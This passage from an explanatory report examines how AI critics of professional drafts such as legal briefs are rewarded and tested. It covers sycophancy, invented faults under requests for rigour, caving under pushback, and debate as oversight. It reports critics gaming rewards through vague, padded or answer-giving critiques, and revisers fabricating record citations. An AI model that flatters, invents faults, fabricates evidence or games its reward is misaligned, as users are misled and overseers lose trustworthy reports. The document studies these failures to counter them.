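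*CriticGEC* (2026) tested this possibility on Chinese grammar correction. Full critiques raised the main score from 19.0 to 46.4. Telling the reviser only that the answer was incorrect helped it find slightly more errors but made its corrections much less precise, because it had no information about what to change.

### When a strong reviser earns the critic's reward

Most professional drafts have no answer key. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called RCO, which used a model as a judge instead. The critic wrote four critiques of each draft, and the reviser wrote five revisions for each critique. The judge compared each revision with the draft twice, once in each order, to cancel out any preference for the text in first or second place. Each critique's reward was the share of its ten comparisons that the revisions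 won, with ties counting as half.

This reward has a serious weakness, because a strong reviser can improve a draft without help from the critique. Suppose the reviser always tightens the lawyer's prose and improves the headings, so the judge prefers every revision to the draft. The figures below are hypothetical.

| What the critic tells the reviser | Revisions preferred to the draft | Revisions preferred to one made without a critique |
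|---|---|---|
| "Several arguments could be developed further" | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The brief avoids the leading case (an invented fault) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The motion cited on page 9 concerns other documents, so nothing shows that counsel objected to the emails | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

If each revision is compared with the original draft, all three critiques get the full reward of 1, including the useless one. Because the rewards are equal, the critic does not learn to prefer the third. Comparing revisions made with and without each critique exposes the useless one, which then gets 0.5, the same as chance. The invented fault gets 0.2, because the reviser wasted space answering it. A critic that replies "no serious fault" can also get 0.5 if the reviser treats this as no critique, so that reply gets a higher reward than inventing a fault.

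The developer has to change what the judge compares. Subtracting the result for an uncritiqued revision from each reward would not help, because all three critiques would then get 1 − 1 = 0. Even when the rewards differ, subtracting the same number from the reward for every critique of a draft leaves A<sub>i</sub> unchanged. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) mentions improvement over a run without a critique as a possible reward, but a fixed baseline like this would cancel out in a group comparison. The developer could still use the baseline to check whether the critic was worth using.

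RCO's results suggest that a critic can earn much of its reward from improvements the reviser would have made without it. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, revisions made without a critique beat the drafts 72.6% of the time, compared with 70.8% for revisions using critiques from an untrained 7-billion-parameter model. By this measure, the untrained critic was slightly worse than no critique, yet it would have earned a reward of about 0.7. Training the critic raised the win rate to 81.1%. On MATH, accuracy rose from 17.1% in the drafts to 24.2% with the trained critic, but revision without a critique already reached 22.9%. With a critic trained from a stronger model, accuracy reached 32.3%, though some of that may have come from the critic solving the problems itself.

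Yu and colleagues also asked people to compare RCO's critiques with those of a critic trained on a model judge's direct preferences between critiques. The evaluators preferred RCO's critiques by 38% to 29.5%, with the rest ties, and preferred the revisions based on them by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27%. How much people like a critique is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it helps.

### Following the chain from fault to repair

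A critique can also earn credit for an unrelated improvement. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tried to prevent this by showing the judge the task, draft, critique and revision together. The judge rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser followed the critique, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether the result still fits the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the reward.

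They compared this with two simpler rewards, one for the quality of the critique alone and one for the improvement alone. They tested on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks on which the drafts averaged 72.33 points. The third column below subtracts the 0.97 points that the reviser gained without any critique.

| Critic | Gain from one revision | Gain beyond revision without a critique |
|---|---|---|
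| Much larger model, untrained | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| Rewarded for the critique alone | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| Rewarded for the improvement alone | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| Rewarded for the whole chain | 2.78 | 1.81 |

The whole-chain critic's advantage is clearer in the third column, where its contribution is almost twice that of the critic rewarded for its critiques alone. Kim and colleagues also gave the reviser a critique that the same critic had written about a different text. The gain fell to 0.55, below the 0.97 without a critique, so the reviser was responding to the critique's content, and irrelevant criticism did some harm. The same test would be useful for any critic of briefs, because if its comments on another lawyer's brief help just as much, the content of its comments is not improving the revision.

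The researchers then used the revisions to train the writing model. The whole-chain reward still scored highest, but only 0.33 points above the improvement reward (75.96 against 75.63). Retraining the critic over three rounds, as the writer improved, raised the score to 76.72.

Model judges produced all of these scores. The only human evidence comes from three university students, who compared texts from the trained writers on 50 tasks without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the whole-chain version's text on 42 tasks and the original model's on 3. They also preferred the whole-chain version to the one trained with the large untrained critic, by 35 to 7. They did not compare the three rewards with each other or read the critiques, so only the model judges' scores support choosing the whole-chain reward over the simpler ones.

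The best critique also depends on who will follow it. For a martial-arts story, a large critic proposed reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives and the ending together, while a smaller critic asked for local changes, such as adding a rival. The model judge rated the large critic's comments higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser followed them much less well (3.50 against 8.75). A critic trained with a weak reviser may therefore learn to ask for easy edits, even if the user is an experienced lawyer who could restructure the whole argument.

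Some of what a critic learns by advising one model also applies to others. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a small critic to advise a model during tasks with many steps, such as answering a question by combining several passages. Its advice also improved three larger models' results, by 9 to 13 percentage points when the passages came with the question but only 1 to 6 when the models had to search Wikipedia. The critic advised only language models, though, and a lawyer may need different advice.

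### Rewarding the feedback without a revision

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic without a reviser. People rated 1,920 pieces of story feedback on three questions: whether the feedback identified the story's biggest problem, whether it was valid and specific to the story, and whether following it would improve the story. A separate reward model learned to predict each rating, and the critic's reward was the average of the three predictions. The third prediction, which they call actionability, stands in for an actual revision.

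Five native English speakers with experience in writing or editing then rated 600 pieces of feedback on a five-point scale. The untrained model averaged 3.55 for overall constructiveness, and training on all three rewards raised this to 3.69. The model trained on actionability alone scored higher, at 4.01, and also received the highest ratings for identifying the biggest problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.19 for overall constructiveness.

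This is stronger human evidence than the students' comparison, because people judged the feedback itself. But the raters did not revise the stories, and they agreed only modestly with each other. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no separate check on whether a criticism is true. A reward for specific, practical suggestions probably gives a critic little reason to say a story is fine. For a legal brief, the suggestion "add the standard of review after the first heading" is specific and easy to follow, but the fault is invented if the brief already states the standard on page 6.

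### Critiques that hand over the answer

A critic can also earn the reward by solving the task itself and telling the reviser to copy the solution, which Polezhaev and colleagues warn may be the best strategy on short tasks. The revision is then correct, but the critic may have explained nothing about the draft. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that leaving out the explanation can hurt learning. A model that learned from rewriting its own work lost 5.90 points on average when the researchers removed the critique from its feedback, but only 0.85 when they removed the correct answer. With the answer alone, it probably learned to state answers without the reasoning behind them.

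Researchers have tried several defences:

- **Filtering.** Tang and colleagues removed critiques that risked giving away the solution from the examples that RefCritic first learned from.
- **A penalty.** *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) concerns a model that rewrites questions to make them easier to reason about. The model loses reward if the rewritten question makes the correct answer too much easier to predict than the original did.
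- **A judge with a veto.** *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes the training of a mathematics tutor. A model judge rejects any conversation in which the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has made an attempt, or lays out the whole solution.

The tutor's rule is too strict for a legal critic, whose most useful advice may be that the brief needs to argue for an exception. A narrower rule would let the critic identify a fault and say how to fix it, but not write replacement paragraphs. The developer could enforce this rule by penalising critiques when the revision copies long passages from them.

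### Judges that favour longer text

If a model judge prefers longer text, a critic can earn reward by asking for more examples, more background and another paragraph on each point. Comparing revisions made with and without the critique does not solve this, because the judge will still prefer the padded revision. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a similar problem in short fiction, where a model trained against a fixed list of criteria learned to raise its score without improving the stories.

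Most courts already limit the length of a brief. A developer can apply the same remedy by holding both revisions to the length of the draft, so that every addition has to replace something.

### Good drafts and faults that editing cannot repair

Professionals' drafts are often good already, which leaves little improvement to reward. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) addresses this by giving more credit for gains near the top of the scale. If the score rises from s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>1</sub>, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

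ln((1 − s<sub>0</sub> + η) / (1 − s<sub>1</sub> + η))

where η is a small constant that keeps the result finite. With η close to zero, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.69, about twelve times as much as one from 0.10 to 0.15. However, the formula also magnifies the judge's mistakes on good drafts, so it needs an accurate judge.

The missing objection is a harder problem because no edit can supply an objection that nobody made at trial. The reviser can argue for an exception or drop the argument, but a judge that reads only the brief may find either version less persuasive than the confident original. The critic would then lose reward for its most important comment.

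The reviser could also invent a transcript page on which counsel objected, and the judge might well prefer that version. In a similar example from Kim and colleagues, a critic asked for recent studies by name in a report on quantum computing, and the reviser added named references but made specific claims about them that had little support. A developer should therefore give no reward for a revision that contradicts the trial record.

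Briefs don't come with an answer key, but planting faults in them could provide one. The specialist who removes an objection from a sound brief knows what counts as a repair, and can write a question for the judge: does the revision cite a real objection in the transcript, argue for an exception, or drop the argument? The reward could then follow RefCritic's pattern, with one point for a correct verdict and the rest for the share of revisions that repair the fault. If a fault can't be repaired, the developer should reward the correct verdict and location, and leave the revision out of the score.

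## Reducing flattery without causing invented faults or easy retreat

Most professionals who want a critique will paste their draft into a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers can reduce flattery by changing the assistant's training or internal workings, and users can reduce it by changing their request. Either approach can go wrong in two ways. The assistant may start inventing faults in sound work, or it may report a real fault and then back down as soon as the user objects, with or without new reasons. If a lawyer talks the assistant out of a correct warning that a brief is missing an objection, the lawyer files the same losing brief as if the assistant had only praised it.

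### Synthetic data and reworded requests

One early remedy was extra training on artificial examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied Google's PaLM models, which agreed with plainly wrong sums when the user did, even when they could identify the sums as wrong. The extra training stopped the models from following users' incorrect opinions. It worked best after the researchers removed examples whose claims the model could not judge. This is a serious limit for legal work, because such examples probably can't teach a model when to insist on the rule about preserving objections if it hasn't already learned that rule.

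Users can try to reduce flattery by rewording their requests, without changing the model. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions on hobbies, relationships and health, then turned each into statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 versions, and two model judges scored the replies for features of sycophancy such as flattery and avoiding disagreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored higher, especially when the user sounded convinced.

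The researchers then compared three ways to reduce sycophancy in replies to the statements. By their estimates, telling the assistant not to be sycophantic cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by a factor of about 1.9. Having the assistant turn the statement into a question before answering cut the odds by a factor of about 2.6. Having a separate model rewrite the statement, so that the assistant received only the question, worked best, cutting the odds by a factor of about 5.4.

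A lawyer could therefore replace "I'm confident the hearsay argument will win" with "How would opposing counsel answer the hearsay argument?" The request would no longer express confidence, but the brief still would, since it claims on page 9 that counsel "opposed" the emails. Parikh found that models' resistance to a leading question depends on its phrasing. Dubois and colleagues' scale has no penalty for unfair criticism, so an assistant that disputed every statement could get a perfect score.

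### Instructions to be blunt or accurate

Telling an assistant to be harsh does little by itself. The "tough evaluator" prompt described earlier mostly lowered scores of 8 to 6 without separating weak papers from strong ones. Detailed instructions about accuracy reduce flattery much more.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions in 500 conversations. A model played a user who pressed the assistant over five messages, for example by sharing work and asking for a reaction, or by resubmitting it almost unchanged. A model judge recorded whether the assistant gave the user unearned support. In a separate set of conversations, the judge recorded whether the assistant was cold, meaning it ignored or distorted what the user had shared about their feelings and situation. The table shows results for four of the eight assistants, first with an ordinary standing instruction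 and then with one that prioritized accuracy.

| Assistant | Sycophantic, ordinary | Sycophantic, accuracy first | Cold, ordinary | Cold, accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

A third instruction kept the rules on accuracy but also asked for proportionate warmth. With it, Gemini was sycophantic in 24.9% of conversations and cold in 0.9%. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 8.2% and never cold. The researchers tuned this instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

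A lawyer preparing an appeal may not mind a cold review. Invented faults would be worse, but *FIGS* does not measure them. Its sycophancy score covers only claims that favour the user, so an assistant could invent a fault in a sound draft and still pass.

Users can also ask the assistant to reason step by step before it reaches a verdict. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this usually reduced sycophancy in six older models. For example, when the user suggested a wrong answer to factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B had first answered correctly, the model adopted the suggestion 51% of the time without reasoning and 25% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8% to 17% with reasoning. When models adopted the user's view after reasoning, they sometimes supported it with calculation errors or one-sided arguments. The lawyer may find a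 flattering review with reasons harder to dismiss than plain praise.

### Changing internal activations

Developers can also steer a model while it is running. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to recognisable traits. Steering means changing those patterns to alter the model's behaviour.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B. They had a model write a neutral reply to each prompt, then rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. A second network split the activations into 65,536 features. The researchers kept the features that grew steadily stronger as the replies became either more or less sycophantic. They either switched off the sycophantic features or pushed the model away from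 them. The steered model was less sycophantic than models steered by comparable methods.

That result depends on a questionable measure. Its three parts record whether a reply validates the user's feelings, makes its point indirectly, or accepts the user's framing. Pulipaka and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna write 200 deliberately cold replies and found that only 2.5% counted as validating. The replies were close to ideal by this measure, yet the *FIGS* judge rated 56.5% of them as failing the user by being cold. A steered model could therefore score better by becoming colder, without judging anything more accurately.

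Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested what else steering changes. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and Lee replied to every answer, right or wrong, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one model, Qwen3-4B, steering reduced the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change. The model changed its answers less often but became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, its threshold *c* moved and its sensitivity *d′* did not improve. Steering had little or no useful effect on the two other models Lee tried.

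### When a request for rigour produces invented faults

The clearest evidence of overcorrection comes from assistants that save notes about their users between conversations. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users describe a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as a failed exam or a report that someone approved without checking. The assistant then wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers loaded this note into a new conversation and asked for brief comments on an argument the user claimed to have written.

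One argument was that a company need not choose between its existing customers and new ones. In ten runs without a note, Claude Opus 4.7 never claimed a flaw, and it praised the argument for rejecting a false dichotomy. The researchers then gave it ten notes, each from a different request for rigour, and it claimed a flaw every time. In one reply, it called the same reasoning a straw man. The note for that reply began "Rigor over reassurance" and came from a student's complaint about easy marking.

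The pattern held across 40 arguments that two model judges had rated as sound. Without notes, the five Claude models tested claimed an argument was flawed at most 4% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 5 did so 65% of the time, Opus 4.7 61%, Fable 5 54% and Opus 4.8 46%. All five models also gave lower marks to fully correct mathematical proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol became only slightly more critical.

Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect, raising the share of incorrect mathematical solutions that Opus 4.7 endorsed from 16% to 22%. Liang and colleagues tested the notes about rigour on sound work and the notes about kindness mainly on flawed work, so their results don't show whether asking for rigour also helps a model find more real faults.

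Even if the assistant found every serious fault, its false alarms could outweigh the benefit. Suppose one brief in five has a serious fault. If the assistant also objects to 1% of sound briefs, about 96% of its objections are correct, but if it objects to 60% of sound briefs, only about 29% are.

The experiment exaggerates how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers scripted the conversations and loaded the notes automatically. But a lawyer who complained months ago about a soft review could get the same effect without knowing a note exists. About 92% of the notes on rigour contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. Reviewing the work in a session without memory avoids the problem.

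In *Hallucinated scepticism*, legal practitioner Guttenbeil (2026) recounts giving AI assistants strong documents and asking them to tear the arguments apart. Almost every time, the "weaknesses" were points the document had already addressed. Some were points the assistant had just praised as strengths. Guttenbeil calls this hallucinated scepticism and compares it with invented case citations, which, unlike invented weaknesses, can be checked against a database.

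This is one person's account, with no count of documents or criticisms, and Guttenbeil considered the criticized documents strong. An author who thinks a document is strong can mistake a real fault for an invented one, as the lawyer with the losing brief probably would. Still, the account fits what Liang and colleagues measured. Guttenbeil also suggests telling the assistant that it may answer that it found no real weakness, and reports that this helps with the problem but doesn't fully solve it.

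### When pushback corrects a model and when it makes it cave

Guttenbeil's main advice is to keep objecting. After three to five rounds, the assistant supposedly drops its invented criticisms and begins to engage with the text. This works only if the assistant responds to pushback by dropping false criticisms and keeping true ones.

Lee found that the result depends heavily on how much the model can write before it settles on an answer. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-4B had a limit of either 96 or 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) to respond to "Are you sure?" With the short limit, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With the long limit, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. After the challenge, accuracy rose by 5.7 points with the long limit and fell by 1.3 points with the short one, though the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

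Requiring a one-word reply may therefore remove the model's best chance to check its answer. Lee had switched off the Qwen models' separate reasoning mode, so short replies may do less harm in assistants that reason before they reply.

An apology also doesn't mean that a model has changed its answer. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. Guttenbeil reports that assistants, when pressed, say they never genuinely engaged with the text. This may be just another attempt to please, and it reveals little about how the assistant produced the criticism.

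Sustained pressure adds another risk. In *FIGS*, 6% of the sycophantic passages the judge quoted came from the assistant's first reply, and 31% came from the fifth. The researchers designed the conversations to build pressure, and the judge quoted the clearest failure, which was not always the first. Even so, Guttenbeil's three to five rounds cover the stage when assistants in these conversations gave in most often.

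### Pressing a critic until its criticisms collapse

Lee's results allow a rough test of this advice. Suppose a review contains equal numbers of true and false criticisms. Withdrawing a true criticism is like abandoning a right answer, and withdrawing a false one is like correcting a wrong answer. The table is based on Qwen3-4B's rates, assuming that each challenge has the same effect and that the assistant never restores a withdrawn criticism.

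| Challenges | True criticisms withdrawn | False criticisms withdrawn | Share of withdrawn criticisms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with short replies | 8% | 12% | 41% |
| One, with full replies | 14% | 43% | 24% |
| Five, with full replies | 52% | 94% | 36% |

After five challenges, the assistant has withdrawn nearly all its false criticisms, as Guttenbeil reports, but also half the true ones. The lawyer sees only that the assistant withdrew the criticisms, one of which may have been about the missing objection. A real assistant would probably not respond identically to every challenge, and these figures come from a small model answering exam questions. But if assistants sometimes withdraw true criticisms, a withdrawal alone doesn't show that a criticism was false.

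Whether pushback improves the review overall depends on the critic's precision. Lee gives a break-even rule for answers that also works for criticisms. If the model abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, pushback helps only when the share that was right to begin with is below

c / (c + k)

(This *c* is the correction rate, not the threshold in signal detection.) With full replies, Qwen3-4B's break-even point is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. If 30 of 100 criticisms are true, one challenge removes about 30 false criticisms and 4 true ones. If 90 are true, it removes about 4 false and 12 true. Guttenbeil's experience suggests a critic with low precision, which makes sense to press. But for most of the reviewing systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of comments were clearly false, and pressing such a critic would do more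 harm than good.

Some of Guttenbeil's pushback gives reasons, and reasons are more useful than repeated disagreement. *FIGS* includes conversations in which the user gives good evidence against the assistant's position. All eight assistants took that evidence into account, with both the ordinary and the accuracy-first instructions. If the assistant claims that the brief avoids the leading case, the lawyer should point to page 14.

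But a mistaken lawyer can also supply what looks like evidence. If the lawyer says that page 9 shows counsel "opposed" the emails, an assistant might drop its correct warning, even though only the transcript could settle the matter. To check how easily an assistant backs down, the lawyer can remove a citation that the brief needs, wait for the assistant to point out that it is missing, and then dispute that criticism as firmly as the others. If the assistant withdraws it too, its other withdrawals are little evidence that those criticisms were wrong.

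### Training a model to hold or change its answer

Developers can try to train the two responses apart. *ReCrit* describes a model that answers a science question, receives a reply that opposes the answer, supports it or asks for a check, and then answers again. The tone of the reply gives no clue to whether the first answer was right. The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
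|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

If the reward depended only on the second answer, the model would be rewarded as much for keeping a right answer as for correcting a wrong one, and penalized no more for abandoning a right answer than for failing to solve a hard question. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the model to reconsider. When the researchers raised this penalty to 0.4, the model corrected fewer errors and abandoned more right answers.

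The full system raised average accuracy after the user's reply from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model. It also abandoned more right answers than the untrained model in all six comparisons (two models on three tests), but accuracy rose because it corrected many more wrong ones.

The increase in caving seems to come from a separate model that reads the candidate answers after the second answer and chooses the final one. The table breaks down the results for the larger model. The paper reports its figures as shares of all questions, and the table converts them into shares of the right and wrong first answers.

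| Version | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.9% | 5.1% | 46% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 8.3% | 7.1% | 46% |
| Reward for both answers | 3.6% | 15.2% | 81% |
| The same, with a model choosing the final answer | 9.8% | 25.4% | 72% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its answers more often, but the changes were no better. Rewarding both answers reduced caving and tripled how often the model corrected its mistakes, which Lee's steering could not do. The model that chose the final answer then raised overall accuracy because more than half of the first answers were wrong, which left many errors to fix. For a critic whose comments are mostly right, the version without that model would be better.

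These were closed questions with known answers, but a developer could adapt the reward to critiques by using matched pairs of briefs, one with the objection and one without. A simulated lawyer would dispute the criticism in the same words each time. The reward would be highest when the critic withdraws a false warning and lowest when it withdraws a true one. The training should also include pushback that cites the transcript, so that the critic learns to check evidence and not simply to hold its ground.

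### Whether the training carries over

Each of these methods could fail outside the situations used to develop it. Pulipaka and colleagues note that nobody has yet established a training fix for sycophancy, since even carefully filtered data can produce it. Shapira and colleagues found that a model can also get better at resisting users' factual errors without flattering their drafts any less.

Training on cases that closely resemble a test may raise the test score without improving the assistant's behaviour elsewhere. *ReCrit* tested only closed science questions, so its results don't show whether a model trained this way would handle a dispute over a brief any better.

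A developer who trains an assistant to withstand pushback on contracts should therefore test it on another kind of document, such as clinical notes, using new forms of pushback and including some sound documents. The scoring method should also be new. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their judge as a reward because a model trained on it would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of ten rules.

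## Debate between two models over the same draft

Pushback can make a critic withdraw a criticism without showing whether it was wrong. Another option is a debate, in which one model must attack the draft, another must defend it, and a judge decides which is right. The judge can be the author, a colleague or a third model.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Applied to a draft, their procedure has five steps:

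1. Both models receive the draft and any records it relies on.
2. The attacker names a fault, and the defender denies it.
3. The models take turns answering each other, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. In training, the winner's reward is the loser's loss. When someone only prompts the models to debate, this step drops out.

The model attacking the draft gains nothing by pleasing the author, because praise would lose it the debate. The model defending the draft benefits from exposing every fault the attacker invents, whereas combining the comments of several critics also combines their false alarms.

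Suppose that page 9 of the lawyer's brief contains this paragraph:

> Trial counsel moved to exclude the emails (Motion to Exclude, Record 212). The plaintiff offered them to prove that deliveries were late. The emails are not business records, because the plaintiff's employees wrote them casually and had no duty to keep them.

The attacker complains that the paragraph ignores the business records exception to the hearsay rule. The defender quotes its last sentence, an argument that the exception does not apply. The attacker could still call that argument weak, but the original complaint is false, and the lawyer can see this from the paragraph alone.

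The attacker then points out that Record 212 is a motion to exclude invoices, so nothing shows that counsel objected to the emails. The defender replies that counsel made the same hearsay argument in that motion. The attacker answers that objecting to the invoices does not preserve a complaint about the emails, and asks for the transcript page where counsel objected to them. The defender cannot cite one. The lawyer opens Record 212, finds only invoices, and confirms the fault.

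Omissions like this were the hardest faults for the systems in Litvak's test. A debate makes a claimed omission easier to check, because the defender could refute the claim with a single citation. But if the defender doesn't refute it, that is weak evidence of an omission unless the defender could search the whole transcript.

### Consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In most experiments, researchers assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for.

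A lawyer who asks an assistant to review a brief is in an open consultancy, and the assistant may well choose the lawyer's side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also compares consultancy to deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. It cites earlier experiments with human consultants in which many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. If the assistant defends the brief and never mentions what the motion at Record 212 covers, nobody else in the conversation has a reason to bring it up.

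### When the judge lacks information

The first experiments gave the debaters evidence that the judge could not see. Irving and colleagues had two programs take turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on text rather than pixels in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story.

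| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made model judges more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancies. In debates, it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. A more persuasive assistant may therefore be more dangerous to consult alone but more useful when another model argues against it.

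The comparison is somewhat unfair to consultancy, since an ordinary assistant would not argue for the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested models that chose which answer to defend. Judges agreed with the model's choice less often when a second model argued against it, which made them less likely to reward a wrong answer. Whether debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone depended on the task.

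### When the judge lacks skill

The lawyer has access to the whole brief and the trial record, but a model in the debate can still supply information by pointing to a page the lawyer hadn't checked. Deciding whether the hearsay argument would persuade a court takes skill, however, and debate has a weaker record on tasks where the person judging the debate struggles even with all the information.

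*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge's score was the average of its F1 on right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

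Across five pairings of critic and judge, too few to establish a rule, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Without a critic, one judge that debate did not help worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%. A lawyer who accepts the attacker's point about Record 212 without opening the record would be making the same mistake.

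In Elasky and colleagues' study, the first critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further argument changed almost nothing. The defender had few invented faults to expose because the critic was free to agree with the solution, and its mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong solutions. A defender would probably be more useful against a critic that must always attack.

Models can also help a weak judge by settling their disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

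Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as models. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again.

| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
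|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |

Some of people's improvement after debate may be due to chance, because their group started below 50% and guessing again would tend to move its score back towards 50%. However, another group started at 52.0% and reached 63.0% after reading debates. That gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it suggests the effect is real. People still chose the wrong statement about 40% of the time.

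### Whether the truth has an advantage

Irving and colleagues' case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. For every false claim, there is a short reply that exposes it.
2. The opposing model can find that reply.
3. The judge recognises that the reply is correct.
4. False claims therefore lose, and training teaches both models to argue truthfully.

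Short replies can settle large questions. Suppose one model misstates how many prime numbers there are below a million. It must then split its total between the two halves of the range, and at least one of those figures must be wrong. The opponent picks that half, the model splits it again, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without counting all the primes.

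Splitting an argument in half to find an error works only if the opposing model knows which half contains it. A model could defend a legal brief with an argument that combines forty emails, three witnesses and a disputed timeline. Its opponent might suspect a mistake without being able to locate it, and the judge could not check the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which an honest model needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. This result is theoretical and does not guarantee that a model will find the weak step in a particular brief.

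Some disputes, such as whether a court will find the hearsay argument convincing, also can't be settled by looking up a fact. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the truthful side of a debate keeps its advantage when statements are hard to check.

The judge may side with a model that attacks the draft persuasively but wrongly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to early information. The rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. They kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary debates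 may mislead people less.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers attribute this difference to speaking order, but they used only four mystery stories and never changed the order within a story. The correct side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could equally be because the latter two were harder.

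Participants who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This supports asking the lawyer a narrow question, such as which documents the motion covers, instead of asking which model argued better, though it does not prove that looking for physical evidence helps.

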